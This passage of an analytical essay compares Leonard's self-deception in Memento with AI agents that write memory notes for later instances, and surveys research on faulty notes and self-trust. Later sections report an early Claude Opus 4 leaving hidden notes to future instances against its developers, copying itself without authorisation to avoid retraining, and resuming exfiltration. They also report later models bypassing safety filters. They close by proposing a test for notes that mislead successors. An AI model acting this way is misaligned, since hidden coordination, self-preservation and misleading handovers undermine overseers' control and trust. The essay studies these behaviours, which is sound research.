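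Managers who remembered their past rank too favourably were particularly likely to be overconfident about the next one. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as newer ones, although they had seen many more rankings. The firm had sent all of them the correct figure, but they couldn't look it up on their phones during the study, so they had to answer from memory.

The same link appears among investors. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Fernbach and Walters, 2021) reports three studies with about 900 investors in total, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been. In two of the studies, investors recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the actual returns. One of these two studies distinguished between remembering a return as better than it was and forgetting a bad trade altogether,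 and found that each error was independently associated with overconfidence.

The findings on managers and investors don't show that flattering memories *cause* overconfidence, because a third factor, such as a general wish to think well of oneself, could produce both. Of the 11 experimental and field studies that Amelio and Zimmermann compare, only Zimmermann's and one on investment decisions were designed to establish what causes the bias in memory. The studies have broadly similar results, but they are different experiments rather than repeats of a single one. Together they are good evidence that people remember things in their own favour, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

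### Whether anybody plans to forget

None of these researchers found people planning to mislead their later selves. They measured errors, and people can make errors in their own favour without intending to. People may enjoy thinking about their successes, return to them more often and so remember them better. Leonard could have come to believe a false story about Sammy in this way, but that wouldn't explain the tattoo of Fact 6 on his thigh.

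Mele argues that ordinary self-deception needs no intention, and his account fits the experiments well. Zimmermann uses the word "suppress" for what his volunteers do, which may suggest something more deliberate. Volunteers who expected a later question also remembered bad news better, as if people forget it only when they think doing so will not harm them. But anyone who expects a question has a reason to remember the answer, even if they had no plan to forget it otherwise.

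An experiment by Galeotti and colleagues (2020), which Amelio and Zimmermann also describe, suggests that the later self plays a part in the deception. Volunteers privately picked a section of a wheel and reported the number that turned up on it. Higher numbers earned them more money, and they could easily lie. Three weeks later, the researchers told some of the volunteers that they could give up part of their earnings, and encouraged them to do so if they had cheated. The researchers then asked all the volunteers how often they had reported each number.

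Among people whose reports looked dishonest, only those who were later invited to give money back misremembered more than volunteers who had been unable to cheat. They couldn't have known about the invitation when they reported the numbers, so their earlier selves can't have prepared the false memory in response to it. More likely, the later self changed the memory to justify keeping the money. In Leonard's case, the earlier self tampers with the evidence.

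A study of family size in Kenya comes closer to a self-authored record, because the researchers still had participants' answers from ten years earlier about how many children they wanted. Müller (2022), as reported by Amelio and Zimmermann, found that participants had on average more children than they had said they wanted, and that they now overestimated that earlier number. Paying them for accuracy didn't seem to make them remember it better, though it did improve their answers to more neutral questions.

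Müller also offered to show people what they had said ten years before. Money affected how many agreed to look among those who hadn't exceeded the number of children they once wanted, but made no significant difference among those who had. Participants couldn't burn or rewrite their old answers, since the researchers held them, but they could decline to read them.

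## How AI agents write notes for later instances, and how far they resemble Leonard

The people in these experiments forgot unwelcome results, but they still knew roughly how they had spent the past month. An *AI agent*, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, starts each run with no information from the last one unless it receives a record. Since 2025, developers have increasingly let agents write those records themselves. Several writers have compared this arrangement to Leonard's, but they mostly focus on his amnesia rather than his lie.

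### Why an agent needs notes

A language model takes in text and calculates what should come next, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its knowledge is in its *weights*, billions of numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), a philosophical study of what language models are, goes through this calculation for GPT-3 and points out that no step of it stores anything. A chatbot can refer to the start of a conversation only because its software feeds the earlier text back into the model.

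That text must fit in the model's *context window*, the limited amount it can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Newer models have much larger windows, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that long coding and research tasks outgrow any fixed window. A bigger window also takes more computing power to process, and models are less reliable at recalling information from the middle of a long text.

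So an agent needs a second part besides the model. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call this part the *harness*. It is ordinary computer code that assembles the text for the model, runs the tools the model asks for and passes back the results. When the window fills up, the harness can clear out old tool results or replace the conversation with a summary, which is known as *compaction*. It can also give the model a *memory file*, text saved outside the window for a later instance to read. (An *instance* is one run of a model, which keeps nothing from other runs unless it is given their records.)

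### One handover on a coding task

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out a method for software projects that take several sessions. AI Engineer (2026), a conference page about the same approach, gives the example of a request to build a copy of the chat program Slack. The handover would go like this:

1. An initial session sets up the files before any real work begins. They include a progress log, a checklist of features and a note of any script needed to start the program.
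2. A working instance takes one feature, such as logging in. It writes the code, tries the feature from start to finish and ticks it off.
3. Before it ends, it records in the log what it has finished and what remains. Anything else it worked out is lost unless it is in the code or some other saved record.
4. The next instance starts with an empty window, apart from its instructions. One of these, which Anthropic's system adds automatically, is to look in the memory directory before doing anything else.
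5. The new instance reads the log and the checklist, then starts on the next feature.

The model can work with stored files only by sending a request to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, which the customer's own software carries out. The customer therefore controls where the files are and what can happen to them.

Leonard finds his notes through habit, and finds some too late. The automatic instruction solves part of that problem by giving each new instance the location of the notes. But an instance may still open the wrong file, or read only the beginning of a long one because the tool cuts off text after 16,000 characters unless the model requests more.

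Anthropic advises agents to tick off a feature only after testing it from start to finish. Without this rule, a tick could mean that the feature works or only that its code has been written, and the next instance couldn't tell which. Leonard's numbered facts are ambiguous in the same way, since "Fact 5" could be something he established or something a caller suggested.

Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of memory helps. In September 2025, it reported that using the memory tool and clearing old tool results together improved performance by 39% on its own internal test of complicated searches. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%, so most of the gain came from discarding old results. The test did not cover coding.

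### The read and write loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes an agent's use of memory with two equations:

```
a_t      =  π_θ( x_t , R(M_t, x_t) , g_t )
M_(t+1)  =  U( M_t , x_t , a_t , o_t , r_t )
```

The first equation describes how the agent acts at step *t*:

- *x_t* is the new input, such as a user's message or the output of a tool.
- *M_t* is everything in the agent's memory at that step.
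- *R* is the reading operation. *R(M_t, x_t)* is whatever it retrieves from memory in response to the input, which is usually only part of what's there.
- *g_t* is the agent's current goals.
- *π_θ* is the *policy*, the rule that turns all this into an action. It is usually a language model, and *θ* stands for its weights.
- *a_t* is the resulting action.

The second equation describes how memory changes after the agent acts. *U* is the updating operation, *o_t* is what the agent observes, and *r_t* is any reward or score. *M_(t+1)* is the resulting memory, used in the next step. Du stresses that in a good system *U* summarises, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, as well as adding entries.

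Leonard's memory, *M*, is his collection of notes, photographs and tattoos, and *R* is his search through them. In scene A he changes the collection (*U*) by writing the caption and the note for Fact 6 and burning two photographs. In scene T his search turns up Fact 6, and he calls Teddy.

Because each action depends on memory and each new memory depends on the last action, an error can carry forward through many steps. Du says that one bad entry can "pollute the store for many steps downstream." Suppose the first instance in the coding project writes "login works" after testing only one account. The second instance reads this and builds a password-reset feature on top of the login. When the reset fails, the second instance looks for the fault in its own new code, adds a workaround and records that the reset needs special handling. A third instance finds two entries that seem to support each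 other, though the second exists only because of the first.

The observation *o_t* feeds into every update and can correct a bad entry, but the agent observes only the results of its own actions, and the entry can lead it to skip the test that would expose the mistake. An instance that reads "login works" has little reason to test the login. Similarly, Leonard's caption on Teddy's photograph discourages him from looking in the basement.

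An agent's memory can also be bad because something is missing from it. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and repeatedly summarises them, so that after a week it has compressed 350 exchanges at least three times. An early instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but disappear by the third, because it came up only once. The agent then calls the database. Unlike the photographs Leonard burns, the instruction is lost without anyone choosing to destroy it. Du calls this loss of detail *summarisation drift* and recommends also keeping the raw records outside the context window.

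### Who compares AI systems with Leonard

Barandiaran and Almendros say that GPT in a sense operates like Leonard. It can use the knowledge it already has but can't form new memories, and needs instructions and context from outside. They say that Leonard uses his notes and pictures to regain the agency he lost to amnesia. They also describe how engineers add external memory and tools to language models to make them more like agents.

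They don't think these additions are enough. In their view, an autonomous agent must at least partly produce and maintain itself through its own activity, set its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Leonard is autonomous in this sense, since he eats, avoids danger and wants revenge whether or not anyone instructs him to. His notes help him pursue goals he already has, while a model's instructions usually supply its goals as well.

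DeepHype's *Forward slash memento* (2026), a blog post, suggests that this difference may be hard to see from the outside. It argues that a little selective memory and a loop that keeps running can produce something that looks just like motivation. This reasonably describes Leonard's hunt, which continues because of his records even after he has forgotten the reasons for each step. But Leonard wanted revenge before he made the records, so his case doesn't show that notes and a loop could create a motive by themselves.

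The post also compares Leonard's tattoos to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. The two serve a similar purpose, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write the CLAUDE.md files, while Claude writes separate notes called *auto memory*. An agent following CLAUDE.md is therefore relying on somebody else's instructions, and only the auto memory is, like Fact 6, a record written by the one who will rely on it.

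Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, made the comparison popular among programmers. In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) compared a language model to a colleague with anterograde amnesia. Unlike an ordinary colleague, a model doesn't gradually learn how an organisation works on its own. He recommended *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, describing their main characters as having fixed weights and context windows that "get wiped every single morning." A daily wipe fits *50 First Dates* better, since Leonard's memory lasts about fifteen minutes.

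*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy wrote that language models were "quite literally like the guy in Memento", except that nobody had given them a scratchpad yet. He wanted models to write down general lessons about solving problems, as people do when they take notes for themselves. Memory files now give models a basic scratchpad, so they resemble Leonard more closely than they did when Karpathy wrote the post.

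Leonard differs from a model with fixed weights because he still picks up habits, and his feelings persist after his memory resets. The model gains no habits from its work and has only the text it is given, so in this respect its amnesia is more complete than his.

In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) liken the long instructions that agents rely on to the notes of a person with anterograde amnesia. In their method, an agent attempts tasks, people correct it with hints, and further training builds the hints into its weights so that it no longer needs them in writing. This is closer to giving Leonard a new habit than a new tattoo. The lesson would also be harder to inspect, since nobody can read a hint in the weights as they could in a file.

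*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems keep a stable identity, compares assistants with people who have Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder most often linked to long-term heavy drinking. It calls an assistant's apparent remembering "theatrical memory", because the system puts old information back into the context without the model having retained it. A model trained to produce plausible text can then seem to have a continuity it lacks. Leonard rarely gives that impression, since he tells almost everyone he meets about his condition.

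### Testing the comparison against Leonard's lie

Amnesia gives Leonard the opportunity to mislead his later self, but his trick also depends on four conditions. An agent with a memory file meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Leonard in scene A | An agent with a memory file |
|---|---|---|
| The writer expects the reset | Yes, he knows he'll forget within minutes | Often, because Anthropic tells the agent to assume it |
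| The reader trusts the notes | Almost completely, if they are in his handwriting | The handover depends on it, but nothing guarantees it |
| The writer can remove contrary records | Some of them. He burns two photographs but leaves the body, the pickup and Teddy | It can delete memory files if the customer's software allows it, but other copies may be out of its reach |
| The reader can't trace the note to its motive | Yes, because he gives no date, source or reason | Often true of the file alone, but the customer may have a log |

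Anthropic adds an instruction to its memory tool warning that the "context window might be reset at any moment." Models can also react to an approaching limit without being told to. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its window. This behavior was nicknamed "context anxiety", though the name isn't evidence that the model felt anything. An agent can therefore act differently because a reset is coming, but Leonard's plan also depends on his later self having forgotten one particular fact.

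The method for handing over a project encourages trust in the notes, because it is meant to let a new session continue without exploring the code again or revisiting earlier decisions. An instance that checked everything would lose that advantage. Still, a model won't necessarily follow a note in its context window. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that language-model agents aren't normal agents, points out that memory is just more context and that a model's output can depart from the record. Leonard habitually trusts his own handwriting, but an agent's trust in a note may vary with its wording or the rest of the context.

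Deleting records is a normal part of an agent's work. Anthropic suggests telling Claude that it can delete files that are no longer relevant, and advises customers to clear out files that nobody has opened for a long time. This is sensible, because old notes otherwise pile up. *Agent memory*, AAIF's overview of the design choices, warns that a memory file can gradually fill with outdated decisions, duplicated facts and guesses, leaving it readable but less trustworthy. But when deletion is routine, a missing file isn't suspicious in itself. If Leonard cleared out his photographs every week, it would be harder to notice that he had burned two more.

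Anthropic's tool also does little to show where a note came from. When an agent views a directory, the standard reply lists file names and sizes, and when it opens a file, it gets the text with line numbers. Neither reply includes an author, a date or the evidence behind an entry unless the writer put them in the text or the customer's software adds them.

*Memanto* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports seven weaknesses that Claude named when the developers asked it about the limits of its memory. They include a lack of provenance, confidence labels, version histories and human-readable audit logs. The developers justify asking Claude by saying that agents are the best qualified to identify such failures. That seems doubtful, because an instance that can't remember its earlier runs can't remember how its notes failed in them. J.C. needed his aunt and his psychologist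 for much the same reason. The list is still sensible, and Leonard's tattoos most obviously lack provenance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Leonard has no complete record of what he did in scene A. An agent's customer could have a complete record of what the agent did to its memory, because the customer's software carries out every memory request and can save a copy. If the software also saved the rest of the session, an investigator could compare a note with what the agent had seen just before writing it. For example, the log might show a failed login test followed by the entry "login works". If the agent can't edit the log, this comes close to the vault that would have protected Leonard's photographs. But the next instance normally reads the memory file rather than the log, so it could still be misled even though the log contains the evidence.

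People can also read an agent's memory. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains how users of a Claude assistant for workplace channels can check and correct what it has saved. Leonard would benefit from an honest person doing this for him, but Natalie and Teddy, who see his records, use what they know about him for their own ends. Somebody with access to an agent's files could do the same, for example by planting a false entry that might look just like the agent's own work.

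Several instances can share one memory. Claude Tag pools what it learns in public channels across the workspace, though each private channel has its own store. *Position* describes agents that run on the same model with separate or partly overlapping memories, and a single agent that switches between memories. One false entry could therefore mislead many instances, even at the same time. If they all repeated it in their reports, their agreement would be no better evidence than Leonard's two notes against Teddy, because the reports would all have the same source. But more readers also make it more likely that one will notice the mistake, which is part of why Sterelny trusts subway maps.

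This also makes "later self" a looser description of the reader. Kania had two doubts about picturing Leonard's life as branches from one trunk: his moods and habits carry over, and there is only one of him at a time. The picture fits AI agents better, because neither doubt applies to instances of a model with fixed weights. They all start from the same training, only text passes between them, and many can run at once.

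The most important difference is that we know Leonard's motive, because he announces in voice-over that he is going to lie to himself, and why. A false entry in a memory file has no such explanation attached, and it could have many causes. The writer may have run a poor test. Automatic compaction on the company's servers may have dropped a qualification that the writer included. An outsider may have prompted the entry by hiding instructions in material the model read. Karpathy warns that models are gullible and vulnerable to this technique, called *prompt injection*.

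Training could also produce misleading notes without anyone intending it. Du describes systems that learn through rewards what to store, summarise and discard. If the rewards depended on work merely looking finished, training might favour notes that make it look finished. Such notes could mislead a later instance as badly as Fact 6 misleads Leonard, but further evidence would be needed to show that the writer was trying to influence that instance. A log with a failed test just before "login works" would show that the writer had access to the correct result, but not whether it had overlooked that result, wanted to satisfy the user or meant to stop the next instance from testing the login again.

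## What studies show when AI agents rely on their own notes

An agent that writes "login works" right after a failed test may have made a mistake, or it may be deliberately misleading the next instance. Most experiments on agents' notes concern mistakes, and honest notes are wrong often enough that a false entry is weak evidence of a lie. Other experiments test whether models accept their own earlier text too readily, as Leonard does with notes in his own handwriting. Much less evidence exists about notes written to influence a later instance, and it comes mainly from artificial tests of one unfinished model.

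### Lessons that get worse as an agent rewrites them

Some agents turn their experience into general lessons and revise them as they complete more tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons stay useful. The tasks included simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, as well as ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

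To rule out bad experience as the cause of bad lessons, the researchers gave the models good experience. In the clearest experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 puzzles in a set without any memory. It then worked through them repeatedly with the correct solutions supplied, updating its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6%, or 10 of the 19. (The abstract says the model fails on 54% of the puzzles, but the rest of the paper gives roughly that figure as its accuracy.) When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

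Some decline was likely anyway, because a few of the first 19 successes may have been lucky. But luck should have affected both ways of writing the lessons, and only one did any harm. Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles gave a similar result. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. By then the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs, though it could solve all 13 without its notes.

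Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do each time it updated its memory:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

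They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but in these figures forbidding it gained about 7 percentage points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. A model that can see a faulty lesson seems to build the fault into the next one. Leonard does this in scene T, when he writes "He is the one" after consulting Fact 6.

The lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. Lessons from one household chore misled agents on a similar chore that differed in a cleaning step. Leonard's note "Don't believe his lies" also lacks such conditions, but he left them out on purpose.

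Agents did better when they could keep their raw records. In a further experiment on the puzzles, some agents had to merge every new experience into a lesson, while others could keep the original record, delete it or merge it. The second group mostly kept the originals and was about twice as accurate as the first. A third group, which could keep and delete records but not write lessons, did as well as the second.

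Lessons can still be useful. On AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, a lesson-writing method gave the best score with two of the four models. Raw records also keep growing, so an agent that runs for long enough has to shorten them somehow.

More capable models had the same problem. When a coding agent had full control over its memory files, all four models that powered it improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. In another test, an automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss by telling the model to distrust its memory.

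In the experiment with the 19 puzzles, the notes misled the later agent, which failed at puzzles it could solve without them. But the agent that wrote the notes could see the right answers, and nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to mislead the later agent.

### A false note about stacking blocks

An experiment at MIT comes closer than average scores do to showing what it is like for an agent to rely on one particular false note, and closer to Leonard's situation. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents had no assigned task and could move around and pick up, place or throw a few objects. Every hour the software cleared each agent's context and put the objects back, but kept the agent's own files. One file was for past events and another for knowledge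 and techniques.

The researchers then gave the agents four tasks and compared them with agents that had never seen the island. The notes mostly helped. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while newcomers got 3.5. But some experienced agents did worse than newcomers at building a tall tower.

Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had written in its notes that placing blocks on top of one another was unreliable, which was false, and that it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited and unedited versions five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since the two versions differed only in their notes, this is good evidence that the false belief had made the agent build worse.

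Agent 9 had also wrongly recorded that it couldn't place the island's rock. In a later session it tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to reach new places. How many resets a written error survives therefore depends on whether a later instance happens to test it. Agent 7's note made a test less likely because it recommended throwing blocks, and an agent that only throws them never finds out that placing them works.

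These agents rarely deleted anything they had written, so an investigator has much more evidence to work with than Leonard's later self has after scene A. False notes also stay in the files alongside true ones as a result.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes another way compaction can mislead. In one case, a time limit stopped a script before it could save its output, but the summary recorded partial results from the screen as if that part of the work had finished successfully. A later session, running on a different version of the model, treated those results as confirmed data.

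This is one person's account of one failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But it does show how "login works" might get into a file without anyone trying to deceive. The results had appeared on the screen, and the summary left out that the script had died.

Summaries also drop instructions. *Lost in Compaction* tested how well summaries preserve limits that a user has set for the rest of a session, such as not deleting any emails without confirmation. On average, the systems tested kept only 17% of these limits. So the case Du imagines, in which an agent loses its instruction not to call the production database, is realistic. It would be a mistake to infer from a missing instruction that the previous instance meant to remove it.

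### Whether models go easy on their own text

Agent 7 followed a bad note, but that doesn't show that it trusted the note *because* the note was its own. To test that, researchers need to show agents the same error and change only who appears to have written it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did something close to this. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Each error appeared once as part of the user's message and once as part of the model's own reply. Tsui then measured how much less often the model reached the right answer when the error seemed to be its own:

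```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply)
                 / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)
```

If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right when the user has made the error, but only 28 when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Two of Anthropic's models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

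The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They missed the rest either way, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognize them as errors.

Tsui attributes this blind spot to the example conversations used to train the models, which rarely include anyone correcting themselves halfway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to find the right answer but didn't do so unprompted.

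Approving finished work is a different task from continuing an answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write corrections to computer code and then rate them. The model rated its corrections either in the same conversation or in a new one, where they appeared as something the user had supplied.

When models rated code in a new conversation, they gave a randomly chosen working correction a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model had written the code in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single turn. In both cases, ratings rose most for faulty code. In a few simulated office tasks, a model that had just leaked a confidential document rated the risk at 0 out of 10, but rated the same action at 9 or 10 when it appeared in a new conversation.

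Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect. The bias came from the work's place in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had just produced it. A later instance normally reads memory files in a new context, as text returned by a tool, so it may judge a note more critically than the instance that wrote it would have in the original conversation.

If so, agents have an advantage over Leonard. He trusts a caption because he recognises his handwriting, while a label saying that a note came from an earlier instance may hardly affect a model's judgement. But neither Tsui nor Khullar and colleagues tested memory files, so this is only a reasonable guess.

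A model may also repeat its mistakes without judging them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at the hundredth step. The researchers checked whether each new addition was correct on its own, so the decline wasn't just an old mistake carried through the sum.

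This also affected larger models, but it had little effect on models that reasoned before answering. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. An agent that reasons may therefore avoid copying the errors in its history but still judge its latest work too leniently.

### Old notes against current information

Leonard's later self rarely has anything better than his notes to go on, but AI agents can often consult a calendar, a database or the code itself. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when an old note contradicts such a source.

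Hu and Ramachandran tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on 150 situations in which a stored note conflicts with information supplied with the request. In a typical case, the note gives the meeting room as Room A, while a calendar entry, which is always right, gives Room B. The smallest model followed a plain out-of-date note 19% of the time, and the three larger ones almost never did.

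The results changed when the experimenters made the note look more convincing, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. With the most convincing version, the largest of the four models followed the note every time, so its accuracy dropped from 100% to zero. It could read the dates correctly, and a note only one day newer was enough to mislead it. It apparently followed the sensible rule that newer information replaces older information, which led it to the wrong answer because the note's date was false.

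An official-sounding source raised the largest model's reliance on the note by 14 percentage points, averaged over the other conditions, compared with 56 for the newer date. Removing a label that marked the text as notes raised reliance by 32 points.

A date therefore protects the reader only if it is accurate. If Leonard had also put a false date on Fact 6, a reader who checked dates might have trusted it more. For an AI agent, the customer's software could add the date and prevent the agent from changing it.

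The test was limited because the largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small for an agent, and the experimenters wrote all the notes. Hu and Ramachandran also found the same failure with text that nobody had described as memory, so special trust in an earlier self doesn't explain why the notes misled the models.

### Hidden notes in the tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found instances of this version leaving "hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. It thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against deploying that version. Anthropic reported the findings in May 2025 in the *system card* for the Claude 4 models, the safety report published with their release.

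Apollo's tests were far from ordinary use. In most of them, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". It never gave the model the usual kind of instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The scenarios had obviously artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. The early version of the model also obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault that Anthropic hadn't yet corrected. Anthropic thought this fault explained most but not all of Apollo's findings. It had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but judged from similar scenarios that this model behaved roughly like its other released models.

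The notes were directed against the developers, and the future instances seem to have been meant as helpers. Those instances could also have been deceived, since Leonard deceives his later self while using him as an accomplice. Apollo's summary doesn't quote the notes, so it doesn't establish whether they were truthful. The findings therefore show a model trying to reach later instances without its developers' knowledge, but they don't show that it tried to fool those instances.

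In another test in the Anthropic card, testers falsely told Claude Opus 4 that it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers without permission, and that a progress file recorded its earlier efforts. The model read the file and continued those efforts without asking whether it should. It generally avoided *starting* such attempts, so the invented history seems to have changed its behavior.

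The reader was misled here, but the testers had made up both the file and the earlier instance. Anthropic described the behaviour as too much deference to the user, who was supposedly the model's past self. The behaviour was still largely present in the finished model. Leonard makes a similar mistake in scene V when he follows the instruction on Teddy's photograph, though he at least thinks he has checked the facts.

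In the other test, the model found fictional evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for military work. It made an unauthorised copy of itself and wrote a log for future instances explaining what it had done and why. This was a serious breach of its developers' trust, but the log was more like Earl's notes in "Memento Mori" than Leonard's, because its reader could see the reasons and reject them.

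The 2026 system cards describe milder problems, but they didn't repeat Apollo's tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as the earlier Opus 4.8, but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In July, Anthropic said its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had caught occasional attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses and were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of the model's own.

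An agent that will bend a rule to finish a task might also leave a failed test out of its handover note if reporting it would hold the task up, so the drive to finish is one motive to look for. A rate of rule-breaking doesn't measure how often handover notes are misleading, though.

None of these findings clearly shows an AI agent deceiving its own successor. The memory experiments measured whether later instances did worse, which in most cases didn't require comparing each note with what its writer knew, so a deliberate lie could have looked like any other bad entry.

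### A test for deceiving a successor

To detect such a lie, researchers would need to know what the writer had seen, give it a reason to hide something, and check whether hiding it changed what the reader did. A test could work like this:

1. An agent works on a long task under a rule that work must stop if a certain check fails. Partway through, the check fails. Software that the agent can't alter keeps a complete log.
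2. The agent has to leave a memory file for a new instance, which won't see the log. In half the runs the writer has something to gain if the task continues, and in the other half it doesn't.
3. People who don't know which runs are which compare each file with the log, and mark false statements and missing results.
4. One new instance gets the original file, and another gets a copy with the failed check put back in. If only the second one stops work, the omission made the difference.

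The last step follows the method Cloos and colleagues used on agent 7, but adds a true entry instead of removing a false one.

The runs without a motive are essential because summaries omit things even when the writer has nothing to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failed check is missing from 8 of 200 files when the writer has no motive to omit it, and from 30 of 200 when it has one. That difference of 11 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance, but it still wouldn't show whom the writer was trying to mislead.

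For that, the researchers could also vary what the writer expects to happen next. In some runs they would say that a person will read the file, in others that only a new instance will, and in others that the writer will carry on with its own context intact. Different explanations then lead to different patterns:

| Why the failed check is missing | Where omissions should be most common |
|---|---|
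| The writer summarises badly | About equally common in every condition |
| The writer wants to impress or mislead people | Where it has a motive and expects a person to read the file |
| The writer wants a later instance to help it mislead people | Missing from reports to people, but not from notes that only the new instance will read |
| The writer wants to mislead its successor | Where it has a motive and expects only a new instance to read the file |

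Leonard would fit the last row, since he would have no reason to write "Fact 6" if he expected to remember where the number came from.

The researchers would need to choose the writer's motive carefully. If they told the writer to finish the task at any cost, a misleading note might only show that the model follows instructions, which is also a weakness of Apollo's tests. A milder motive, such as a nearly finished task, would be more informative but would probably produce fewer lies.

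The model might also realise that it was being tested. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 write in its private reasoning that it was probably in a test. That reasoning might sometimes state a plan to mislead the next instance as clearly as Leonard's voice-over does in scene A. Finding no stated plan would be weak evidence that the model had none, because Anthropic also found that its written reasoning often left out important information that had influenced its actions.
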